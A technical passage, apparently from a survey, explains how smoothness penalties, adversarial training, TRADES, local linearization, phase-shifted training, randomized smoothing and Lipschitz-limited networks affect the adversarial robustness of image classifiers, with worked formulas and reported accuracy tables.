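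As in the earlier bound on steepness, differentiating a function multiplies each of its waves by $2\pi i$ times the wave's frequency. Parseval's identity states that the total squared size of a function equals the total squared size of its Fourier transform. Together they give, for a score gap $g$ that fades out far from the data,

$$\int \|\nabla g\|^2\, d\mathbf{x} = \int (2\pi\|\boldsymbol\zeta\|)^2\, |\hat g(\boldsymbol\zeta)|^2\, d\boldsymbol\zeta .$$

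With a squared-gradient penalty, each frequency component of the learned function adds a term proportional to its squared amplitude times its squared frequency. A squared-curvature penalty uses second derivatives, so its terms grow with the fourth power of frequency, and doubling a component's frequency at the same amplitude makes its term 16 times as large.

The earlier ripple, with amplitude 0.3 and frequency 10, has an average squared slope of about 178, while the trend's is 0.25. A gradient penalty applied everywhere would therefore remove the ripple long before it flattened the trend. This is the best argument for expecting smoothness penalties to work as described in the explanation under test.

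However, the size of the penalty does not match the risk. The earlier ripple of amplitude 0.0003 and frequency 10,000 makes far fewer pictures vulnerable to small changes, but it has the same average squared slope, and its curvature penalty is a million times as large.

Parseval's identity also covers the whole input space, while training applies the penalty only at the training pictures. At a crest the ripple has no slope, so a gradient penalty there includes only the trend's 0.25, even if the boundary is 0.035 away. The ordinary loss makes this worse because it falls as score gaps rise, so placing crests on the training pictures lowers it. A curvature penalty does register the ripple at a crest, where the ripple curves most, but misses it a quarter-cycle further on, where the slope is steepest and the curvature is zero.

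### Noise in the training pictures

Adding Gaussian noise to training inputs acts approximately like a gradient penalty. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, attribute this result to Bishop (1995). Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value and that the network has a single output $f$ with squared-error loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. Expanding the loss to second order and averaging over the noise adds

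$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(\|\nabla f\|^2 + (f - y)\,\nabla^2 f\Big),$$

where $\nabla^2 f$ is the sum of the second derivatives. The first-order term has disappeared because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other. If the network fits well, its errors $f - y$ are as often positive as negative, so the last term averages out and a penalty on the squared gradient remains.

The penalty is weak. For a CIFAR-10 picture and $\sigma = 8/255$, its weight $\sigma^2/2$ is about 0.0005. Typical noise moves the output only about 1/55 as far as a change of the same L2 length along the gradient, so it adds only 1/3,072 as much to the squared error. This fits the earlier finding that training on noise offers little protection against chosen changes. (Randomized smoothing, which also adds noise when the classifier is in use, has different properties.)

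### A flat loss with a close boundary

These penalties act on the gradient of the loss, which can shrink even if the boundary doesn't move. With two classes, the length of the loss gradient is $(1-p)\,\|\nabla g\|$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the true class. In the earlier example, multiplying all the scores by ten raised $p$ from 73% to 99.995% without moving the boundary. The gap became ten times as steep, but the factor $1-p$ fell from 0.27 to 0.000045, so the squared gradient of the loss fell about 350,000-fold. Scaling increases the penalty on misclassified training pictures, because it makes their loss steeper, but a network that fits its whole training set has no such pictures.

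Ross and Doshi-Velez found something very similar with defensive distillation, which divides the network's scores by a temperature during training but not afterwards. They used a temperature of 50, so the finished network's scores were 50 times as large as the ones used in the training loss. On MNIST and notMNIST, the loss gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. FGSM then returned the original pictures unchanged, so the network appeared robust. It no longer did when they used pictures made to fool another network, or when they aimed the attack at a chosen wrong class. The loss for that class is steep because the network gives it almost no probability.

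Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) among those who had noted the problem. When gradients are masked, a weak attack fails but a strong one succeeds, so high accuracy under a weak attack is poor evidence that a penalty worked. Attackers can avoid part of the problem by following the gradient of the score gap instead of the loss, because the score gap doesn't flatten out as confidence rises.

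A penalty can also cover the function beyond the training images themselves. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes work by Raghunathan and colleagues that minimises a bound based on the largest gradient in a ball around each training input. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes penalising a bound on the curvature of the whole function. With such bounds, the penalty can't be low just because an image sits on a crest, where the gradient is small but the function is steep nearby. However, they may also penalise steepness in regions that contain no images.

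### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training picture with the highest loss that an attack can find nearby:

$$\max_{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol\delta).$$

In practice, PGD searches for the maximum, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, the maximum is about $\ell(\mathbf{x})$ plus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. So to first order, adversarial training also penalizes large gradients.

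Adversarial training differs from a squared-gradient penalty when the attack can move over larger distances. A ripple of amplitude $A$ can change the score gap by at most $2A$, however fast it oscillates. If the attack can move at least half a cycle, it can subtract up to 0.6 from the gap with a ripple of amplitude 0.3, but only 0.0006 with one of amplitude 0.0003. A squared-gradient penalty treats these two ripples alike if the smaller one oscillates 1,000 times as fast. Adversarial training mostly penalizes amplitude, which determines how many pictures a ripple exposes to attack, and it can detect a trough even when the picture sits on a crest. This assumes that the attack finds the trough.

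Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked at what adversarial training does to the shape of the loss. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on pictures altered by DeepFool. At 100 test pictures, the curvature of the loss fell sharply. They also attacked the network before and after, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
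|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

If the original network's scores had been linear over this distance, a one-step attack would have worked nearly as well as a twenty-step attack. The difference between 38.0% and 0.2% is evidence against a strictly linear explanation of this network's flips. It doesn't show that the score gap oscillates, because a gradual change in the gradient's direction would also make a single step less effective. After the extra training, simple attacks worked almost as well as elaborate ones, as expected if the loss were nearly linear.

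The fall in curvature is harder to interpret, because curvature depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score halves the curvature of the score gap without moving the boundary. Scaling the scores does not change the combination $2\nu g/s^2$ from the earlier correction to the first-order distance, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the curvature on its own.

### Penalising curvature

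To find out whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, minimises

$$\ell(\mathbf{x}) + \gamma\,\|\nabla \ell(\mathbf{x} + h\mathbf{z}) - \nabla \ell(\mathbf{x})\|^2 .$$

The unit vector $\mathbf{z}$ points in the direction of an FGSM step. If the loss were linear, the two gradients would be equal and the penalty would be zero. Penalising the curvature in every direction would take a lot of computation, but the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, and the gradient tends to point towards them.

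Because the step $h$ has a definite length, the fourth-power rule holds only for slow waves. For a wave with $k$ cycles per unit along $\mathbf{z}$, the average penalty is $4\sin^2(\pi k h)$ times the average squared slope. That grows like $k^4$ while $kh$ is small, then falls to zero when the step covers exactly one cycle, because the slope is the same at both ends. (They give $h$ as 1.5 and pixel values as running from 0 to 255. A step of length 1.5 would then change each value by about 0.03 of a grey level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead, it is about 7 grey levels, close to the 8 that the attacks allow, so this seems the likelier reading.)

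Twenty epochs of CURE gave CIFAR-10 networks a good deal of robustness. The attack below is PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255:

| Network | Training | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
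| WideResNet-28×10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy against perturbations of up to 12/255, compared with 33% reported for adversarial training. The researchers also checked the wider CIFAR-10 network for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and its accuracy was 44.5% under an attack that does not use gradients.

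"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" concludes that adversarial training succeeds because it reduces curvature. Its experiments show that CURE, a penalty on the curvature of the loss, can produce most of the robustness of adversarial training. But a steep score curves the loss even if the score is linear, so CURE probably reduces the score's slope as well.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

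Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss strays from its linear approximation anywhere within the attacker's reach:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, \mathbf{x}) = \max_{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,\ell(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta) - \ell(\mathbf{x}) - \boldsymbol\delta\cdot\nabla \ell(\mathbf{x})\,\big| .$$

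They first measured it in CIFAR-10 networks that had trained on adversarial examples from PGD with different numbers of steps:

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of $\gamma$ | Unaltered pictures | Under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The networks in the first two rows had learned to defeat their training attack by making the loss vary so rapidly around the training pictures that the gradient at a picture gave little information about the loss a short distance away. A stronger attack flipped every prediction. Of all the experiments with smoothness in training, this one comes closest to fitting the ripple explanation, because rapid variation near the pictures and a nearby boundary appeared together, and both went away with better training.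 However, the variation came from training against a weak attack. An ordinary network need not have it, because ordinary training does not reward misleading an attack.

Qin and colleagues then turned the measurement into a penalty, the local linearity regulariser (LLR):

$$\ell(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, \mathbf{x}) + \mu\,|\boldsymbol\delta^*\cdot\nabla \ell(\mathbf{x})| ,$$

where $\boldsymbol\delta^*$ is the change at which the linear approximation fails worst. The two penalties correspond to a simple inequality. For any allowed change, the loss cannot move further than the linear prediction plus $\gamma$. With just two search steps per picture and no gradient term, the penalty produced 44.5% accuracy under the strong attack, while two-step adversarial training produced none.

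The first penalty can work alone because the loss is a curved function of the score, so it departs from linearity even when the score is a steep straight line. Suppose the score gap is linear in the input and an allowed change can lower it from 2 to −2. With two classes, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13, while the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.48, so $\gamma$ is at least 1.52. Qin and colleagues prove more generally that $\gamma$ limits the slope of the loss for the usual training losses, up to the error of a quadratic approximation. For this reason, neither LLR nor CURE can separate the effect of removing oscillation from the effect of reducing steepness.

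Researchers can directly remove creases, one source of high frequencies in the learned function, by replacing the ReLU with softplus, which has a rounded corner. Qin and colleagues found that, under the strongest attack, this raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 46.89% to 49.79% but lowered that of a network trained with TRADES, described below, from 50.84% to 50.53%. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low-curvature units largely prevent the loss of robust accuracy that often sets in late in adversarial training. Low-curvature units that are not smooth also helped, so creases themselves do not seem to be the main problem. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a linearity penalty to stop low-compute adversarial training from collapsing the way the one-step and two-step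 networks did.

### Keeping the output consistent

The remaining methods compare a network's predictions on a picture and on an altered copy. Virtual adversarial training penalises the divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, using the change of limited L2 length that makes this divergence largest. The penalty does not involve the true label, so it also works on unlabelled pictures. Miyato and colleagues designed the method mainly for learning from few labels.

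The divergence is zero when the two pictures are identical and cannot be negative, so it starts out flat and grows with the square of a small change. The penalty therefore approximates a penalty on the squared slope of the output in the worst direction, which concentrates the smoothing where noise is least effective. Miyato and colleagues find that direction with a short iterative calculation, and training takes at most about three times as long as usual.

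TRADES applies the same idea to robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two groups, the pictures that the network already gets wrong and the pictures that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. For two classes labelled $y = \pm1$ and a score $f$ whose sign is the prediction, they minimise the average of

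$$\phi\big(f(\mathbf{x})\,y\big) + \max_{\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(\mathbf{x})\,f(\mathbf{x}')/\lambda\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a decreasing loss. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second rewards a picture and its altered copy for being on the same side of the boundary. With many classes, the second term becomes a divergence between probabilities, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out, and a few steps of PGD find the altered copy.

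Zhang and colleagues describe the second term as encouraging a smooth output. Their toy example shows when smoothness is the wrong goal. The inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between consecutive intervals of length $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels makes no ordinary errors, but an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can flip every prediction. A constant classifier's predictions cannot be flipped, but half of them are wrong. Because the correct labels themselves vary quickly, removing that variation from the classifier makes it more robust only by making it less accurate.

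### How the methods compare under stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of about 57% for TRADES, compared with about 47% for the best of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had reviewed. When Qin and colleagues attacked the published networks more strongly, accuracy fell to 52.58% for TRADES and 37.57% for CURE.

Qin and colleagues also retrained all the methods in the same design of network, a WideResNet-40-8 with softplus units. The attacks on CIFAR-10 have a limit of 8/255, and the strongest one pushes each picture towards every wrong class in turn:

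| Training | Unaltered pictures | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak attack but third under the strongest. Qin and colleagues take this drop of about 8 points as a possible sign of some remaining gradient obfuscation. They emphasise how little LLR loses when the attack gets stronger, but TRADES loses even less. DeepFool greatly overestimated the robustness of all four methods, with accuracies between 58.73% and 65.87%, so the distances it reports for robust networks deserve particular caution.

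On 1,000 ImageNet test pictures with a limit of 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR used two search steps per picture in training, while adversarial training used 30, and it finished in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, every method fell below 8%, and the altered pictures visibly contained parts of objects from other classes.

These figures show that penalties that promote smoothness could match or slightly beat 2019 adversarial training methods against attacks from that year, but they do not establish which method leads now.

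### Phase-shifted adversarial training

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Phase-shifted Adversarial Training* that adversarial training learns the high-frequency components of the function slowly, which leaves the predictions oscillating near each data point. They also report that helping the network learn these components makes it more robust. These findings seem to contradict the smoothing account.

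To compare frequencies, they split the training labels into a slow part and a fast part. The slow part at a picture is a weighted average of the labels of all the training pictures, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$y_j^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_m y_m\, e^{-\|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_m\|^2/6}}{\sum_m e^{-\|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_m\|^2/6}} .$$

The fast part is what remains of the label after the slow part is removed. The network's outputs were split in the same way, and each part was compared with the matching part of the labels during training. Training with adversarial examples reduced the error in the fast part more slowly than ordinary training did.

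The formula uses distances between whole pictures, so the comparison isn't limited to one direction, but the size of those distances is a problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, two typical CIFAR-10 pictures are nearly 20 units apart, which gives a weight below $10^{-27}$. Even at half that distance, the weight is only about one ten-millionth. Each picture's own label has weight 1, so the slow part would be almost exactly the label, and the fast part would be almost zero except for a few pictures with very close neighbours. The measured error would then depend mainly on those few pictures. The comparison makes more sense if Kim and colleagues rescaled the distances, but they don't mention doing so in the paper.

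At every scale, the method uses the network's outputs only at the training pictures, so it cannot detect oscillation in the space around a picture. It can show that a network has not yet fitted labels that differ between neighbours, but such a network would normally be too smooth, not too jagged. The claim that predictions oscillate near data points is therefore an inference that Kim and colleagues did not test directly. Qin and colleagues did measure the loss around pictures, and found it jagged only when the attack used in training was too weak.

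Kim and colleagues also prove that spectral bias persists in adversarial training. Their theorem bounds the share of the training signal that comes from frequencies above $\eta$ by a constant times

$$\max\{N, d^d\}\,\eta^{-2s},$$

where $N$ is the number of training pictures, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and $s$ is 1 for ReLU units. For CIFAR-10, $d^d$ is about $10^{10713}$, so the factor multiplying the constant does not drop below 1 until $\eta$ reaches about $10^{5357}$. Like the general result of Ramasinghe and colleagues, the theorem describes a limit and has no practical force at the frequencies that could matter for a photograph.

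The method itself, PhaseAT, rests on the fact that multiplying a slow function by a fast wave produces a fast function. A wave of 1 cycle per unit times a wave of 100, for example, contains the frequencies 99 and 101. A network can therefore learn something slow and leave the multiplication to supply the speed. PhaseAT computes

$$\sum_m e^{i\omega_m (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p})}\, H_m\big(F(\mathbf{x})\big),$$

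where $F$ is a shared network, each $H_m$ is a small classifier on top of it, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the first principal component, the direction in which the training pictures vary most. Only this part of the method is restricted to one direction. Kim and colleagues used three classifiers. One always has frequency zero, and the others draw their frequencies at random, favouring those at which the outputs on ordinary and adversarial pictures differ most along $\mathbf{p}$. The adversarial pictures come from a single FGSM step with a random start.

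On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, PhaseAT did better than the methods they compared it with. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, and adversarial weight perturbation, which alters the weights as well as the pictures during training, was the strongest rival:

| Network | Training | Unaltered pictures | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack without Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | One-step adversarial | 84.0% | 43.8% | 41.0% |
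| ResNet-18 | Adversarial weight perturbation | 81.8% | 54.8% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-18 | PhaseAT | 86.2% | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | One-step adversarial | 82.1% | 54.4% | 51.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial weight perturbation | 86.9% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PhaseAT | 88.8% | 62.3% | 59.2% |

On a 100-class version of ImageNet, PhaseAT had 35.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 33.0% for multi-step adversarial training. Giving the one-step method as much training time as PhaseAT raised its ResNet-18 accuracy only from 41.0% to 44.1%, so extra time does not explain the gain. But PhaseAT differs from the one-step method in several ways, including extra classifiers and an extra loss term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency.

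Gradient masking is a serious possibility here. Kim and colleagues found that frequencies ranging up to 50,000 worked best. Unless the projection $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}$ has a very small range, a tiny movement along $\mathbf{p}$ then takes the highest-frequency waves through many cycles. The extra term in the loss also trains the network to give different predictions when an attacker sets all the shift frequencies to zero, which makes that attack's gradients less useful. The frequencies are also random, so an attacker's gradient changes from one run to the next.

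Kim and colleagues took some of this into account. When they averaged the gradient over many random draws and imitated the way the network chooses its frequencies, the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD fell from 61.5% to 59.5%. They left Square, the attack in AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, out of the main comparison because randomness alone can defeat it. In a separate test, PhaseAT had 76.5% accuracy under Square, compared with 52.1% under the gradient attacks, so Square isn't a useful check of its robustness.

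The gains, if real, do not require the score gap to vary quickly around individual pictures. The gap can change quickly between classes and slowly near each picture, and Kim and colleagues interpret their results as smoother predictions near the data. A simple attack could test whether the added waves protect the classifier or only make adversarial changes harder to find. The attacker would keep every change at right angles to $\mathbf{p}$, which holds the phase of each wave fixed and rules out only one of 3,072 directions. Kim and colleagues do not report such an attack. If it lowered PhaseAT's accuracy to that of one-step adversarial training, the waves would have been making nearby boundaries harder to find instead of moving them away.

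## Guarantees proved for smoothed and slope-limited classifiers

When an attack fails, as some did on phase-shifted training, the boundary may have moved or may only have become harder to find. A certified radius removes this doubt because it is a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. Researchers obtain certified radii mainly by averaging a classifier's answers over random noise or by building a network whose slope cannot exceed a known limit. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

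### Averaging over noise as a filter

Suppose that a classifier replaces its score gap at a picture with the average gap over many copies of the picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The noise moves each copy to a different place on any wave in the score. If these moves are long compared with the wave's cycle, crests and troughs cancel in the average. For a wave of frequency $\zeta$, the average over the noise $\delta$ is

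$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(2\pi\zeta(t+\delta))\big] = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\zeta^2}\cos(2\pi\zeta t).$$

The wave keeps its frequency and position, but its amplitude shrinks, and much more so at higher frequencies. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a wave of 1 cycle per unit keeps 95% of its amplitude, one of 5 cycles keeps 29%, and one of 10 cycles keeps 0.7%. Gaussian averaging is therefore a low-pass filter on function frequency. The same formula holds in thousands of dimensions, because only the noise component along a wave's direction changes the wave's value, and that component has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction.

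Averaging over noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ reduces the amplitude of the earlier ripple, which has 10 cycles per unit, from 0.3 to about 0.002. The linear trend does not change, because the noise raises and lowers it equally. At the crest where the trend is 0.2, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.202, but the distance to the boundary grows from 0.035 to about 0.40.

Averaging therefore separates oscillation from steepness, which the training penalties could not do. It would not change the sensitivity of the linear checkerboard classifier.

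But removing fast waves moves the boundary away only if the slow part of the gap keeps the picture on the correct side. Three gaps from an earlier example all reached zero after a move of 0.05, and averaging with $\sigma = 0.05$ affects them differently. The steady slope $0.5 - 10t$ is unchanged. The oscillation $0.5\cos(10\pi t)$ shrinks to about $0.15\cos(10\pi t)$, which still crosses zero at 0.05 because there is no slower trend to keep the gap positive. The curved gap $0.5 - 200t^2$ drops by $200\sigma^2 = 0.5$ everywhere, which puts the boundary on the picture itself.

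### How randomized smoothing certifies a picture

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned noise averaging into a practical method with a proof. They start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier's answer for a picture is the class that the base classifier is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling:

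1. It makes 100 noisy copies of the picture, runs the base classifier on each, and takes the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. It makes 100,000 new noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count it computes a lower bound on the candidate's true probability, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns the candidate and a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

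New copies are necessary in the second step because a class that won the first vote may have won partly by luck. If the top class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, the certified L2 radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a normal distribution into standard deviations, as in the bound for the two concentric spheres. For $p_A = 0.9$, $p_B = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$. Sampling costs very little of this. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63.

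The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius.

### Why the radius is right

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the base classifier that is easiest to attack among all those with the same vote shares. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. If it gives 90% of the noisy copies one label, the picture is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, or 0.64 when $\sigma = 0.5$. Moving the picture 0.64 towards the boundary splits the vote evenly. Every other classifier with the same vote shares can withstand at least as large a change.

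Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for any input change longer than $R$, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares for which the original class would lose the vote.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius from slopes. Let $f$ be 1 where the base classifier answers "panda" and 0 elsewhere. This function jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Its average over noise, $\hat f$, is smooth, and its slope in any direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 is

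$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla \hat f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{x}+\sigma\mathbf{z})\;\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. For a given vote share $p$, this is largest when all the "panda" votes lie on one side of a flat boundary. The slope is then the height of the bell curve at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, divided by $\sigma$. That height is also the rate at which $\Phi$ itself rises, so converting vote shares into standard deviations cancels it. The result is that $\Phi^{-1}(\hat f)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however rough the base classifier is.

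In the worked case, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ starts at 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ starts at −1.28. Each can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the gap of 2.56 between them shrinks by at most 4 per unit. They cannot meet before the picture has moved $2.56/4 = 0.64$.

(Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler limit of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ on the slope of $\hat f$ when $\sigma = 1$, and remark that both limits give the same radius when the vote is close. The simpler one gives only half the radius there. Its proof allows $f$ to range from −1 to 1, and using the actual range of 0 to 1 would halve the limit and make the remark true.)

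### Votes and scores

The smoothed classifier averages votes instead of scores, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies have a score gap of 0.1 in favour of "panda" and the rest have a gap of −2. The average gap is −0.11, so averaging scores would reject "panda", while voting would choose it by nine to one. Vote shares stay between 0 and 1 whatever the scale of the scores, so multiplying a network's scores by ten does not enlarge the radius. Salman and colleagues attack and train smoothed classifiers using averaged class probabilities, because votes have no useful gradient, but they certify the votes.

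When noisy copies vote on the label, the filter acts on a function that jumps between 0 and 1 rather than on the score gap. In the ripple example with $\sigma = 0.05$, about 73% of noisy copies keep the original label at the crest where the trend is 0.2. The vote changes at a distance of about 0.4, so voting moves the boundary about as far as averaging the scores does. Yet the formula guarantees a distance of only 0.031, less than the 0.035 that the picture had before smoothing. The guarantee must also hold if the other 27% of the votes come from a single region just beyond a flat boundary, whereas here they come from thin slabs on both sides.

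In this example, raising the noise to $\sigma = 1$ increases the guarantee to about 0.37, because the trend then influences the vote more than the ripple does. But a real picture would be hard to recognise under that much noise.

### Certified accuracies of smoothed classifiers

A base classifier trained on clean pictures usually does badly on very noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier. They searched for a change to each picture that lowered the true class's average probability over noisy copies, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered picture. Adversarial training aimed at the base classifier instead gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

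| Pictures | L2 radius | Certified, noise training | Certified, adversarial training of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 7% | 18% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 9% | 17% |

Each figure comes from the best classifier for that radius, so no single classifier achieved all the figures in a column. The ImageNet figures were measured on 500 test images. With pre-training on ImageNet and 500,000 extra unlabelled images, the CIFAR-10 figures reached 81% at a radius of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel value, or of 8 levels in each of a thousand values.

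Later work avoids retraining the base classifier on noise by passing each noisy copy through a denoiser and then labeling the result with an ordinary pretrained classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier in the theorem. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe the current form of this approach, in which the denoiser is a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers the same way.

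Denoisers make mistakes, though. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between the original and the denoised picture grew with the noise level $\sigma$, so the classifier's inputs became less like its training pictures. They searched for noise that the denoiser would handle badly, trained the classifier on the resulting pictures, and report the best certified L2 accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

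The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to transformers and very large networks as well as the small networks of 2019. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification for this reason, but notes that it is designed for classification, so using it with a model that answers in free text requires some adaptation.

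### The price of noise

Certifying one picture took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100 noisy copies. The accuracy was 65%, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force it to abstain by moving a picture to where the vote is nearly tied, and the certificate does not rule this out.

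The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Larger radii therefore require stronger noise, which makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1$.

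(The printed results of Cohen and colleagues list $\sigma = 0.5$ as the best choice for a radius of 2.0. With 100,000 copies, that noise level cannot certify more than 1.91, so the entry probably belongs to $\sigma = 1$, and the accuracy that goes with it is 44%, not 57%.)

### Networks with a limited slope

The other way to obtain certificates is to divide the score gap by a limit $K$ on how fast the gap can change, as described earlier. This needs no random noise, but it is hard to find a $K$ that is both provable and small.

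A network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For AlexNet, the product of the eight layer bounds was about 790,000, so a score gap of 10 would guarantee a radius of about 0.00001. The product is a loose bound because it is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

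Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any distances, so it stretches no direction more than another, and any number of such layers has a combined Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The activation functions between them must not increase distances either. The absolute value works well because its slope is always 1 or −1, while a ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and so discards small changes to them.

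Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this design with one to two billion parameters. The attention layers in transformers, which decide how strongly each part of the picture influences the others, have no simple slope limit. LipNeXt instead mixes neighbouring parts of the picture by moving some of its feature maps one position up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. A blur does not preserve all distances because it weakens fine patterns.

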